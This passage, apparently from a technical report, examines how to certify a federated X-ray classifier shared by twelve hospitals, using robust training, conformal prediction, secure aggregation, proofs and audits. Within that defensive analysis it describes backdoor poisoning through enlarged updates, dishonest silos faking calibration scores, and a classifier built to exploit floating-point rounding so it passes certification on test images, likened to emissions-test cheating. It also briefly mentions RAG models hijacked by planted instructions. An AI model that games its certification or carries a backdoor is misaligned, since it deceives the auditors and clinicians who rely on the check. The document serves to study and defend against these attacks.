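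A better solution is to separate the test hospitals from the members. Each test hospital needs only the finished classifier, some labelled cases and a way to return one number. The federation could draw 40 hospitals at random from a national register and ask them to run the test. If all 40 passed the agreed threshold, the federation could be 95% confident that at most 7% of the register would fail, ignoring measurement errors. If four refused, the federation could count them as failures, which would raise the bound to 21%. Leaving them out would bring back the original problem, since hospitals with poor archives are probably more likely to refuse.

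Existing tests at many real institutions can't support such a bound because the institutions weren't chosen at random. If the 32 institutions in Zenk and colleagues' test had been chosen at random and had all passed a threshold fixed in advance, the upper bound on the share of institutions that fail would have been 9%. That test also found failures despite good averages, which is a reason to set a threshold for each important group of patients as well as one for the whole hospital.

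### Training for the worst case

The federation can also prepare for unfamiliar hospitals through distributionally robust training, which minimizes the highest average loss over a chosen set of distributions. Ordinary federated averaging instead minimizes the average loss over the members' pooled cases.

In agnostic federated learning, the method of Mohri and colleagues, this set contains every mixture of the members' distributions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the members' losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Training for the worst mixture therefore amounts to training for the worst member.

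Mohri and colleagues prove that the benefit of agnostic training can remain even with unlimited data. In their example, the model receives the same input for every case. The example can be restated with two hospitals of equal size, where every patient at the first has pneumonia and half the patients at the second do. Ordinary training leads the model to predict a 75% probability of pneumonia, which gives a logarithmic loss (the usual measure) of 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second. Agnostic training leads it to predict 50%, which lowers the loss at the second hospital to 0.69 but raises it to 0.69 at the first.

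*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) explains that the members' true losses are unknown and that the guarantee for agnostic training depends on how many cases the smallest member has. The paper groups phones into larger units because each phone has only a few hundred samples. The twelve hospitals could likewise group hospital 12, which has 3,000 images, with hospital 10, since both use portable machines, but training would then protect the two only as a group.

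A new scanner can produce images that no mixture of the members' images contains. *Robust Federated Learning* (2020) therefore has each participant train the model against distortions of its own data. Each participant looks for the change of scale and offset that most increases its loss, minus a penalty for the size of the change, and then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. For X-rays, such changes would include the changes in exposure and contrast that hospitals might list in an input claim. The resulting model may be more robust, but the search uses gradient ascent and may miss a worse distortion, so the loss reached in training isn't a proven limit.

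Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, combine the two ideas. They draw a Wasserstein ball around each member's data, with its own radius, and train for the worst mixture of distributions from these balls. If each ball contains its member's true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss for any mixture of the members' cases. For all twelve balls to contain their members' distributions with 95% probability, each must do so with about 99.6% probability. If the members are very similar, one ball may cover all their distributions, which makes the condition easier to meet. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated predictions of market demand.

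This guarantee covers the buyer if its distribution of patients and images is a mixture of the members' distributions. It can also cover an unfamiliar hospital if the balls are large enough to include that hospital's distribution, but the buyer again needs evidence that the radius is large enough. Testing the classifier at outside hospitals drawn at random from a register supports conclusions about the hospitals on that register without a radius, regardless of how the federation trained the classifier.

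## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A hospital with its own labelled X-rays can also use conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the X-ray classifier, the set may be "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or both. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

### A cutoff from nineteen X-rays

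The method needs calibration cases, which are labelled X-rays that played no part in training. In the simplest version that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe, each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. For 90% coverage, the hospital sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes as its cutoff the score at rank

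k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

Suppose the hospital has 19 cases and the three highest scores are 0.45, 0.62 and 0.81. Then k is 18 and the cutoff is 0.62. For a new X-ray, the hospital returns every label that scores 0.62 or less, meaning every label with a confidence of at least 38%. If the classifier is 90% confident of pneumonia, the set contains only "pneumonia". If it is 55% confident, the set contains both labels.

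The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the next patient comes from the same source as the 19, her score is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 scores. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%, and then the set contains her true diagnosis. The 90% coverage holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets are larger.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 19 cases, there is an 8% chance that the cutoff will cover fewer than 80% of later patients. With 1,000, the actual coverage is typically within about a percentage point of the target.

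Lenders can use the same steps to predict an amount, such as the loss on a defaulted loan. The score is then the size of the prediction error. If the cutoff is €1,500 and the model predicts a loss of €4,000, the answer is the range from €2,500 to €5,500.

A classifier can have high coverage and still be useless. At the outpatient hospital, where 3% of images show pneumonia, always returning "no pneumonia" would give 97% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score tends to cover too few of the hard cases and too many of the easy ones. The hospital could set separate cutoffs from pneumonia cases and clear images, but a cutoff for 90% coverage requires at least nine cases of the class. Finding nine pneumonia cases there would take about 300 images.

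### One cutoff for twelve hospitals

Pooling scores from several silos gives more calibration cases, and *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this setting. If K hospitals have N calibration cases in total, the cutoff is the score at rank 0.9 × (N + K), rounded up. For twelve hospitals with 100 cases each, the cutoff is the 1,091st lowest of 1,200 scores, and coverage is between 90% and 91%.

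This figure applies to a mixture of the hospitals' patients, in which each hospital's share is proportional to its number of calibration cases plus one. Here each hospital supplies one patient in twelve. Coverage of 94% at ten hospitals and 70% at the two with portable machines would satisfy the guarantee, because the average is 90%.

The hospitals can send summaries of their scores instead of the scores. The server estimates the cutoff from these, and an error in the cutoff's rank weakens the guarantee. If the rank may be off by 1%, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 88.9%.

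In *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (2023), each participant sends only one number, a chosen quantile of its scores, and the server takes a quantile of these numbers. Averaging them instead can fail. If each hospital had a single case, the cutoff would be the average score, which would usually cover far fewer than 90% of patients. The method's coverage bound depends only on the number of participants, the number of cases each holds and the ranks chosen for the two quantiles. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) warns that one-shot methods that assume participants have similar data can miss their coverage target severely when the inputs differ.

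### When the next patient comes from a different mix

The rank argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that if all 20 records were shuffled, nobody could tell from them which patient came last. *FedCF* (2025) points out that this condition is broader than independent sampling. For example, X-rays drawn at random from an archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. The federated version needs only partial exchangeability, which means that each hospital's new patients must be exchangeable with its own calibration patients, but not necessarily with those of other hospitals.

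A different patient mix violates the assumption. Suppose the outpatient hospital's cutoff covers 91% of clear images and 58% of pneumonia images. If 3% of its images show pneumonia, overall coverage is 90%. At the referral centre, where 18% of images show pneumonia, the same cutoff covers only 85%, even if the classifier performs the same as before on each kind of image.

If only the class proportions differ, the referral centre can correct by weighting the scores. Pneumonia is six times as common there, so each pneumonia score counts six times and each clear-image score counts 0.85 times. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) addresses this kind of difference and builds prediction sets for each participant. As with FedCert, the correction fails if pneumonia looks different on another hospital's scanners. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under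 Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) allows for more general differences and also gives each participant a separate guarantee.

A hospital with 100 recent labelled cases can avoid the problem by setting its own cutoff. The guarantee then applies to its own patients, and the true coverage is typically within three percentage points of 90%. The hospital has to recalibrate when its patients or scanners change.

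### False scores from dishonest hospitals

When the hospitals share a cutoff, one of them can shift it by reporting false scores. If a dishonest hospital reports 100 scores of 0, as if the classifier had been perfect, the 1,091st lowest score overall is only the 991st lowest of the 1,100 honest ones, and guaranteed coverage for the honest hospitals' patients falls to 89.2%. If it reports 100 scores of 1, coverage rises to 98% or 99% and many more X-rays get both labels. If two hospitals did this, the cutoff would rise to 1 and every X-ray would get both labels.

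Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, proposed a defence called Rob-FCP. Each silo sends the server a histogram showing the share of its scores in each of several intervals, and the server measures the distance between every pair of histograms. If the server expects one dishonest hospital among twelve, it calculates the average distance from each hospital's histogram to the ten most similar ones, excludes the hospital with the largest average, and sets the cutoff from the other eleven. For example, if honest hospitals have about 70%, 20% and 10% of their scores in three intervals, a hospital that reports 100%, 0% and 0% stands out. The defence requires a majority of silos to be honest.

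Rob-FCP was tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), two photograph collections, brain recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study, and images of stained tissue (PathMNIST). Between 10% and 40% of the silos were dishonest, and the target coverage was 90%. The table shows the results with 40% dishonest silos.

| Data | Coverage when scores are falsely low: undefended | With Rob-FCP | Average labels per set when scores are falsely high: undefended | With Rob-FCP |
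|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.5% | 89.9% | 10 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 89.7% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 82.5% | 90.3% | 200 | 43.7 |
| Sleep study | 83.5% | 90.1% | 6 | 1.4 |
| PathMNIST | 83.7% | 90.0% | 9 | 1.3 |

The low coverage probably results from low scores, although Kang and colleagues attribute it to falsely high ones. If 40% of all scores are 0, the cutoff covers about 83% of honest cases, close to the figures in the table. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) also attributes low coverage to low scores.

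When dishonest silos copied an honest one's histogram, the filter could not recognise them, but coverage still stayed between 89% and 92%. Coverage fell further when the server misjudged how many silos were dishonest. On Tiny-ImageNet, it fell to 86.8% when the server assumed far too few and to 88.0% when it assumed too many. A similar error could occur among the twelve hospitals if the filter excluded an honest hospital with portable machines because its scores looked unusual.

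Rob-FCP also has a proved bound on the loss of coverage. Its main term is

P = (H × z / 2√n) × (1 + (M/n) × 2/(1 − τ))

where H is the number of intervals, n the smallest number of cases at any honest silo, M the total number of cases at dishonest silos, and τ the ratio of dishonest to honest silos. The factor z allows for sampling error in all the histograms at once. With one dishonest hospital among twelve, 1,000 cases at each, ten intervals and 95% confidence, z is 3.5 and P is about 1.8. A loss of 180 percentage points leaves no guarantee at all. Reducing it to five points would take about 1.3 million cases per hospital. A second term grows with the differences between honest hospitals, and adding cases at every hospital in equal proportion doesn't reduce it.

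The hospitals can get a much stronger guarantee against falsely low scores by raising the rank of the cutoff. If the server takes the 1,100th lowest of the 1,200 scores instead of the 1,091st, coverage for honest hospitals' patients is at least 90% no matter what one hospital reports. A dishonest hospital could still enlarge the prediction sets, so Rob-FCP's filter remains useful.

Lari and colleagues point out that Rob-FCP assumes participants train the model honestly. Poisoned training alone doesn't invalidate coverage, because the rank argument holds for any finished model. But poisoning can enlarge the prediction sets and spread out the honest hospitals' scores, which makes false scores harder to identify. In Lari and colleagues' method, participants exchange only a random part of the model in each round, which weakens the effect of random noise sent by an attacker. Their analysis covers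 a linear model and attackers who can't adapt to which part is being shared.

### Dishonest sources at the moment of use

Each hospital can run a finished classifier on its own, but some systems consult several institutions for every answer. In federated retrieval, each institution searches its own documents and scores the possible answers, and a central hub combines the scores. A dishonest institution can therefore lie both during calibration and when the system answers a question.

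*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) uses the fact that the same institutions are honest at both stages. With 16 institutions and at most two dishonest, the honest institutions could be any group of 14 or more, which gives 137 possible groups. The hub keeps an answer if at least one of these groups would keep it using that group's scores at both stages.

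In one example, the question is which of four dry materials conducts electricity, and a lower score means a more plausible answer. Fourteen honest institutions report 0 on the calibration questions, and on this question they give copper 0 and wood 0.1. Two dishonest institutions report 0.8 in calibration and 0.9 for every material. A simpler method might include both dishonest institutions when it sets the cutoff, which gives 0.114, but exclude them when it scores wood, which gives 0.1. Wood would then fall below the cutoff and stay in the prediction set. But within any single group of institutions, wood scores 0.1 above that group's cutoff, so the new method returns only copper.

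The method reached 90% coverage in every test where the number of dishonest institutions did not exceed the declared limit. In simulations, five of seven common ways of combining scores missed this target when dishonest institutions reported low scores during calibration and high ones afterwards, one by more than 30 percentage points. The plain average also missed it on real question collections. Three of the four collections were medical, but the small language model that scored the answers did little better than guessing, so these tests measure what is lost by adding protection rather than the quality of the answers. The method also reached its target with 16 copies of a stronger model, some hijacked by planted instructions.

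If institutions fail at random, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the probability that too many fail. With 16 institutions that each fail independently 5% of the time, the probability that more than two fail is 4.3%, so coverage is at least 86%. The institutions must all score the same calibration questions. Exam questions are easy to share, but hospitals would need a set of X-rays that every member is allowed to see.

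### Errors among the answers a system gives

A prediction set that contains both possible labels always counts as correct when measuring coverage. Suppose 600 of 1,000 X-rays get both labels and the other 400 get one. At 90% coverage, all 100 errors are among those 400, so a quarter of the single-label predictions are wrong. A doctor who acts on single-label predictions needs a limit on their error rate instead of a guarantee of overall coverage.

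A selective error certificate provides one. The system answers only when a score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise, and the certificate limits the error rate among the answers it gives. Akter and colleagues calculate such certificates from noisy histograms that protect privacy. If no threshold meets the error limit while accepting at least 5% of answers, the system abstains on every question, as it always did with a limit of 10%. With a limit of 20%, the results on HaluEval, where half the answers contained unsupported claims, depended on the privacy limit ε:

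| Privacy limit ε | Trials with a certificate, out of 200 | Answers accepted in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 200 | 14.0% |
| 8 | 183 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 11 | 12.4% |
| 2 or 1 | 0 | none |

Even without noise, the system abstained on 86% of the questions. On separate test questions, it averaged 4.7 errors in about 45 accepted answers. At those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.7% to 24.1%, so the test doesn't confirm that the rate is below 20%.

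Certification depended heavily on the score that decides which answers to accept. On the other collection, with a looser limit of 30% and ε at 4, one score led to a certificate in 2 of 200 trials and another in all 200. No score was best on every task. Certification also used each calibration answer 30 to 78 times, while the privacy guarantee covered only a single use. Protecting a patient whose record was used that often would require more noise, which would cause still more abstentions.

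### An average over patients or a promise about one

A certified radius guarantees that small changes to one X-ray won't alter the model's answer, though that answer may be wrong. Coverage measures how often prediction sets contain the true diagnosis, averaged over patients. Coverage of 90% therefore doesn't mean that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of containing her diagnosis. Among patients X-rayed at the bedside, for example, coverage might be 70%.

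Like the average guarantee in RRISE, the coverage guarantee doesn't hold for deliberately altered X-rays. An attacker who made the prediction sets wrong for ten chosen patients would barely change the average coverage over 10,000 patients.

For ordinary variation such as scanner noise, a coverage guarantee is often more useful than an input certificate. The hospitals' input certificates don't cover this noise, but the calibration scores already reflect it if the calibration images come from the same scanners as the new ones. Calibration also needs only one run of the classifier per image, instead of runs on 100,000 noisy copies, and the hospital can send X-rays whose prediction sets contain both labels to a radiologist first.

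A coverage guarantee that holds on average suits a lender forecasting losses over thousands of loans, but not one that has to defend a single refusal. Lenders also have to calibrate on loans old enough to have known outcomes, so coverage can fall at the start of a recession, when they most need the forecast.

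## Checking the assumptions when no one can see all the data

Every certificate in the previous sections depends on assumptions. Some matter to only one method. For example, CRFL requires a convex loss and limits on the attack, voting requires fixed identities, and claims about outsiders require hospitals to be drawn at random. The seven assumptions in the table matter to nearly all the methods. When one of them is false, the software still prints a certificate that looks the same as a valid one.

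| Assumption | How the certificate becomes false | Sign of trouble | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos report true results | A hospital claims more certified images than it has, or tests only easy ones | A repeat run certifies fewer | An auditor at the hospital |
| Test cases stayed out of training | The model has learned the test cases, so its score is too high for new patients | The score drops on newly collected cases | An auditor who compares the two lists |
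| Labels are sound | The model repeats errors in the labels and gets credit for them | A second reader disagrees | Independent radiologists, or a credit bureau for loans |
| Preprocessing is identical | A permitted change reaches the model enlarged | One file gives different pixel values at two hospitals | The hospitals, with a shared test file |
| No patient or customer appears at two silos | One person counts as two, or is in training at one silo and in the test at another | Identifiers match | A neutral party that compares encrypted identifiers |
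| The server is honest | The hospitals certify one model and use another, or the server leaves out updates | The hospitals' copies of the model differ | The hospitals |
| Everyone applied the agreed noise and training steps | The noise is weaker than the proof assumes | Repeating a step from the records gives a different result | An auditor with the records, or special hardware |

A certificate for a single X-ray requires the fewest assumptions. A hospital that certifies its own image needs correct preprocessing and properly drawn noise, but it doesn't need the server or the other hospitals to be honest. Figures for the whole federation depend on far more of the assumptions in the table.

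### One hospital inflates its result

In the example, the hospitals certified 936 of 1,200 X-rays, or 78%. Hospital 12, which uses portable machines, certified 52 of its 100. If it falsely reported 100, the pooled total would rise to 984, or 82%. After subtracting the 3.5-point margin for 1,200 images, the federation would claim at least 78.5%, which is more than the 78% actually certified. The margin doesn't prevent this because it only accounts for chance variation in the sample.

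The lowest result among the twelve also rises, from 52% to 61% (hospital 10). A buyer who relied on the lowest result would expect too much of the classifier.

If hospitals choose the size of their own test sets, one of them can distort the pooled figure far more. Hospital 12 could report that it certified all 1,000 of its test images, which would raise the pooled figure to 1,884 of 2,100, or 90%. The federation should therefore fix the sizes in advance. With 100 images per hospital, the server can allow for one false report by counting the highest result as zero. In this example it would report 884 of 1,200, or 73.7%, which is below the true 78%. If all the hospitals were honest, the same rule would lower the reported figure from 78% to 70.7%.

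A false report can also be a mistake. Hospital 12's engineers might have counted every correct answer, including those with a certified radius below 0.5.

An auditor can catch a large exaggeration quickly. Of the 100 images that hospital 12 claims to have certified, 48 have no certificate. If the auditor picks ten at random and repeats the certification, the chance that all ten pass is less than 1 in 1,000. This takes 18 minutes at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed. The auditor should reuse the recorded noise, because a borderline image can pass one run and fail the next. Small exaggerations are harder to catch. If the hospital had claimed 62 images instead of 100, all ten would pass 15% of the time.

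Repeating the run doesn't reveal a biased choice of images. A hospital could pick the 100 clearest X-rays in its archive and report the result truthfully. To prevent this, the auditor can draw the test cases at random from the hospital's register of examinations.

### Leaked tests, duplicate patients and wrong labels

Test cases often leak into training when a hospital divides its archive by image instead of by patient. Suppose 20 of 100 test images show patients whose other X-rays were in the training data. If the classifier certifies 95% of these and 75% of the rest, the hospital reports 79%, although the figure for new patients is 75%. The hospital can find this leak by comparing patient ID numbers, but it can't tell whether a test patient was also in another hospital's training data.

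Duplicate patients also weaken certificates against poisoning. The record-level privacy method assumes that each record belongs to one hospital. If a patient has records at two hospitals, the hospitals' privacy limits add up.

The hospitals could look for shared patients with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists share. Scrambling names and birth dates with a public formula doesn't keep them private, because anyone can scramble a list of likely names and dates and compare the results. Even a good method misses a patient whose name is spelled differently in the two lists. Lenders have an easier task if one credit bureau already links each borrower's loans.

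Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured accuracy. If radiologists at one hospital tend to miss faint pneumonias, the classifier learns to miss them too, and these misses are counted as correct because they match the hospital's test labels. An independent radiologist can bound the share of wrong labels by rereading a random sample without seeing the original labels. If she rereads 59 of the 1,200 test images and finds no wrong label, the hospitals can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the labels are wrong. At least 73% of the test images, instead of 78%, would then be both certified and correctly classified. Before lenders can check their labels this way, they need a common definition of default, since one may record a default after 90 days of missed payments and another only when it writes off the loan.

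### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

The simplest form of secure aggregation uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose two hospitals' updates for one parameter are 0.3 and 0.5. They secretly agree on a mask of 7.1, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 7.4 and −6.6. It learns nothing useful from either number alone, but adding them gives 0.8, the sum of the original updates. With twelve hospitals, each can share a different mask with every other hospital.

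Masking protects patients because an update can reveal the records behind it, but it also hides a dishonest hospital. In the earlier example of robust averaging, eleven hospitals returned values from 0.20 to 0.30 and the twelfth returned 50. With masks, the server receives only the total of 52.75, which might suggest an attack but wouldn't show which hospital was responsible. If the twelfth hospital had returned 0.9, the total would be 3.65, which might not look suspicious. Krum, the median and clipping all need the individual values.

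Secure aggregation doesn't hide everything from the server either. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack that recovers training records from the aggregated models alone and works out which records came from the same participant. The attack requires a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit, a design that is common for tables of loan data but not for images.

The conflict matters more for some certificates than for others. Certificates based on voting don't require the server to inspect individual updates, but institution-level privacy certificates do, because the server has to clip every update.

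### Proving that an update is small enough

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) used such proofs to limit the size of masked updates. Each participant first sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment hides the number from the server and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that each number, or the sum of the squared numbers, is within the limit. The server can also combine the commitments to check that the masks cancel.

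With these proofs, each hospital can clip its own update and prove that the result is within the limit. The privacy certificates require this clipping, which secure aggregation had blocked. But a size limit alone doesn't certify any prediction, and an update within the limit can still come from invented X-rays.

In Lycklama and colleagues' simulations, one of the 30 or 40 participants in a round could plant a backdoor by greatly enlarging its update. Limiting the size of updates stopped this attack, but was much less effective against attackers who took part repeatedly and targeted unusual inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style. For hospitals, an unusual input might come from a patient with a rare disease. A dishonest hospital would also have more influence than the simulated attackers, since it supplies one update in twelve and takes part in every round.

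*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduces the amount of data participants send by using one short commitment for the whole update. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any check that can be written as a series of additions and multiplications. Its participants verify one another's proofs, and the system removes updates that fail. The table compares the resources one participant uses in one round.

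| System | What it proves | Largest update timed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size within a limit | 818,000 numbers, partly by extrapolation | For 262,000 numbers: about 155 seconds to create the proof, 51 to 75 MB to send |
| ACORN | Size within a limit | 1.05 million numbers | For 818,000 numbers: about 230 extra seconds, 1% more data |
| EIFFeL | Any check written as arithmetic | 10,000 numbers | For 10,000 numbers and 100 participants: about 11 seconds, 94 MB |

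A ResNet18 network, which Alfarra and colleagues used for small photographs, has about 11 million parameters. If running time and data transfer keep growing in proportion to the number of parameters, ACORN would add nearly an hour per round, and RoFL would send at least 2 GB. The hospitals could manage this for a few rounds, but 100 rounds with ACORN would take about four extra days. They could instead freeze most of the network and train only its last layers.

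Lycklama and colleagues cut the time to create a proof from 154 seconds to 9 by checking only a random selection of the numbers in an update, which the server chooses after it receives the commitments. They assume that a harmful update exceeds the limit in at least 0.5% of its numbers. Checking about 3,700 numbers then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of missing such an update. But a hospital that enlarged only one of 262,000 numbers would escape detection about 98.6% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack through so few numbers very difficult, but Bell and colleagues reject random checks in a similar system because changing one or a few numbers by a large amount can corrupt a model. A certificate has to cover every permitted attack, so the hospitals should check all the numbers.

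A dishonest hospital can also try to stop the training. In RoFL, if a participant uses the wrong masks, the server detects that the total is wrong and has to abandon the round. The version of ACORN in the table also stops when it detects cheating. EIFFeL can remove the false update and continue, but it tolerates at most two dishonest hospitals out of twelve.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes false contributions in three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for a more robust version of ACORN with 1,000 participants. A dishonest participant can then influence the sum only by choosing a false update within the permitted range. Armadillo's settings assume that at most 5% of participants are dishonest. One dishonest hospital in a group of twelve would exceed that limit, at 8.3%.

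Another approach splits each update among several servers that don't share what they receive, and *PINE* (2023) provides a way to prove that an update split like this is within a size limit. Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers. Twelve hospitals may find it easier, because they are already separate institutions and two or three of them could each run a server.

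### Checking the server

The systems above mainly protect the server from the participants. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the server's owner wants to accept only valid updates. But if the owner is one of the hospitals, or a company that sells the model, it might have a reason to accept an invalid one.

The easiest check is for participants to compare fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the model file that change if any parameter changes. Bell and colleagues recommend doing this before each round, because a dishonest server can send particular participants models designed to extract their data. Repeating the comparison after training confirms that all twelve hospitals certified the same model.

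The hospitals also need to know that the server added up their updates correctly. If the masks cancel completely, the server can publish all twelve masked updates. Each hospital then confirms that its own is on the list and repeats the addition. More elaborate schemes check the addition with cryptographic proofs, including *EIFL* (2026), which addresses an untrusted server. Repeating the addition doesn't show whether the server then added the right amount of noise. To check that, an auditor needs the noise itself or the secret number that generated it.

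### Proving the training and the test

In principle, a hospital could prove that it ran the agreed training on a committed set of images, or that the final model certified 84 of its 100 committed test images. Nobody else would need to see the images. But the proof would show only that the calculation was correct, not that the images came from real patients or that the labels were right.

The difficulty is the size of the calculation. Certifying one handwritten digit with the small digit model from the earlier examples takes about 784 million multiplications, because the model has to classify 100,000 noisy copies of the digit. The checks that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues timed had fewer than 40,000 multiplications. A ResNet18 needs about 1.8 billion to classify an X-ray once. General-purpose proof systems are also slower than specialised ones. When Lycklama and colleagues proved limits on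 8,192 numbers, their specialised proof took 5.5 seconds, while the general-purpose alternatives took from three and a half minutes to nearly five hours.

Buyers should therefore check exactly what a proof shows. *ZK-FedMed* (Byeon, 2026) adds a zero-knowledge proof to the shared medical model after each round. According to the paper, auditors can use it to confirm that the declared aggregation produced the model and that no participant contributed too much. But the proof shows only that the server has a model that matches a published commitment and is below a size limit. A server that ignored every hospital's contribution and made up a model within the size limit could also produce a valid proof.

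Hardware attestation avoids most of this computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The other hospitals can then confirm that hospital 12 ran the agreed training or certification program. If the program also records a fingerprint of its input files, the other hospitals can confirm that it used the same files each time.

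Attestation suits large models better because the processor runs the program directly instead of proving every multiplication. If the training runs on a graphics card, the card needs the same protection. The hospitals also have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip, and Hospital 12, which owns the machine, could try to break into it. Hospital 12 could also feed invented X-rays to the correct program.

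### Rounding errors and weak random numbers

Even if everyone is honest, rounding errors can invalidate a certificate. Proofs use exact numbers, but software usually keeps about seven significant digits and rounds off the rest. Smoothing works because the noisy copies of an X-ray overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered X-ray. When software adds noise to a pixel, rounding can leave a trace of the pixel's original value, which may let a classifier tell the two sets of copies apart.

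Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that detects these traces. For a one-pixel image with brightness 0.82, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed classifier gave a different answer for a black pixel, only 0.82 away. They also built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, although every photograph had a misclassified version within distance 1.

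A dishonest vendor who knew the test images could use this method to pass certification with a model that behaves normally on all other images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the car makers whose engines detected emissions tests. This risk is a good reason to keep test images secret until the model is final.

One solution is to draw each noisy pixel directly as a whole grey level, with probabilities calculated to very high precision. The software never adds noise to the original pixel, which avoids the rounding errors that a network could exploit. On ordinary networks, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that these networks rarely exploit rounding by accident. Certifying a CIFAR-10 photograph took 9.87 seconds, up from 9.82, when all the photographs shared one set of noise, and 31.7 seconds when each had fresh noise.

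Sharing the noise is allowed even when the hospitals divide a failure probability of 0.001 among 1,200 images, because this calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent. But they should draw the noise after training ends, so that no one can train the model to do well on those particular noisy copies.

Deterministic methods have a similar problem. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also demonstrates attacks that exploit rounding, and proposes interval arithmetic as a defence. The software rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. In the earlier loan example, the lowest possible score was 0.96 and the threshold was 0.9, so rounding could not change the result, but it could for an applicant whose score is almost exactly 0.9.

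Poor random numbers can do more damage than rounding. Suppose a hospital divides the 100,000 noisy copies among 100 processors, and a programming error gives every processor the same random seed. Each processor then produces the same 1,000 copies. If the vote is unanimous and σ is 0.25, the software reports a radius of 0.95, but 1,000 different copies support a radius of only 0.62. The hospital can detect the error by searching for identical copies.

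The proof also requires each answer to be independent of earlier ones. Some networks adjust to the group of images they are processing, and engineers have to switch this off before certification.

Certificates against poisoning need noise that an attacker can't predict. The seed for the server's training noise must stay secret during training, because a dishonest hospital that knows it can design its update around the noise, and the privacy limit then no longer applies. The seed for certifying finished models can be public, and the hospitals can create it together. Each commits to a random number, then all reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the seed. This seed is unpredictable as long as at least one hospital chose its number at random and none refuses to reveal its own.

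### What an auditor can settle

The hospitals can check many of the assumptions without advanced cryptography. The table compares three organisational methods.

| Assumption | Visit to the hospital | Shared reference test set | Signed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True results | Yes, by repeating a sample | No | Only that nobody changed the report later |
| Test cases kept out of training | Yes, within one hospital | A poor score here may be a warning | Only when the hospital fixed its list |
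| Sound labels | Yes, by rereading a sample | No | No |
| Identical preprocessing | Yes | Yes, if all the outputs match | Only which software version ran |
| No duplicates across silos | No, unless the auditor can compare several lists | No | No |
| Honest server | Only with a visit to the server | Only that the hospitals' models give the same answers | Yes, if they include fingerprints of the models and updates |
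| Agreed noise and training steps | Yes, by repeating some of them | No | Only which settings and seeds the hospital recorded |

A visit can check the most assumptions, but only if the auditor can repeat earlier training steps. She could rerun one training round on the stored images with the recorded seed and compare the result with the update the hospital signed. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, so the federation has to agree on how large a difference to accept. If the auditor visits three hospitals a year at random, a dishonest hospital has a 42% chance of avoiding a visit for three years. The federation could have every hospital visited before it issues the first certificate and use random visits after that.

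A reference set might contain 200 X-rays with agreed labels that every hospital may legally hold. Each hospital runs them through its own software, and any difference in the pixel values reveals a preprocessing fault. The set shows how well the classifier works on those 200 images, but not on the hospital's own patients. A hospital that has seen the images could train on them, so the federation needs new ones for each version.

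Logs are most useful when software acts on them. Zhang and colleagues' platform signs its audit records and refuses access if a required approval is missing or has expired. This prevents a hospital from continuing to train unnoticed after its ethics approval ends, although the hospital could still sign a false result.

Contracts give the auditor the right to enter, require the hospitals to keep their images and seeds, and set the penalty for a false report, though they can't detect one. They can also require hospitals to disclose shared owners and suppliers, which none of the technical checks would reveal.

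Even with these checks, auditors must take some facts on trust. An auditor can compare X-rays with appointment and billing records, but a hospital that controls all three could falsify them together. If several hospitals use the same faulty diagnostic guideline, their labels will agree, and a second reader trained in the same way may not notice the errors. Lenders can compare repayments with bank statements from outside the consortium, which a dishonest member would find much harder to falsify than its own loan records.

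## What clinical regulators could accept

The twelve hospitals can't sell their X-ray classifier for use on patients until they meet the medical device rules. One organisation, perhaps the hospital that runs the coordinating server, has to apply as the sponsor and answer for the whole device, including training images it has never seen.

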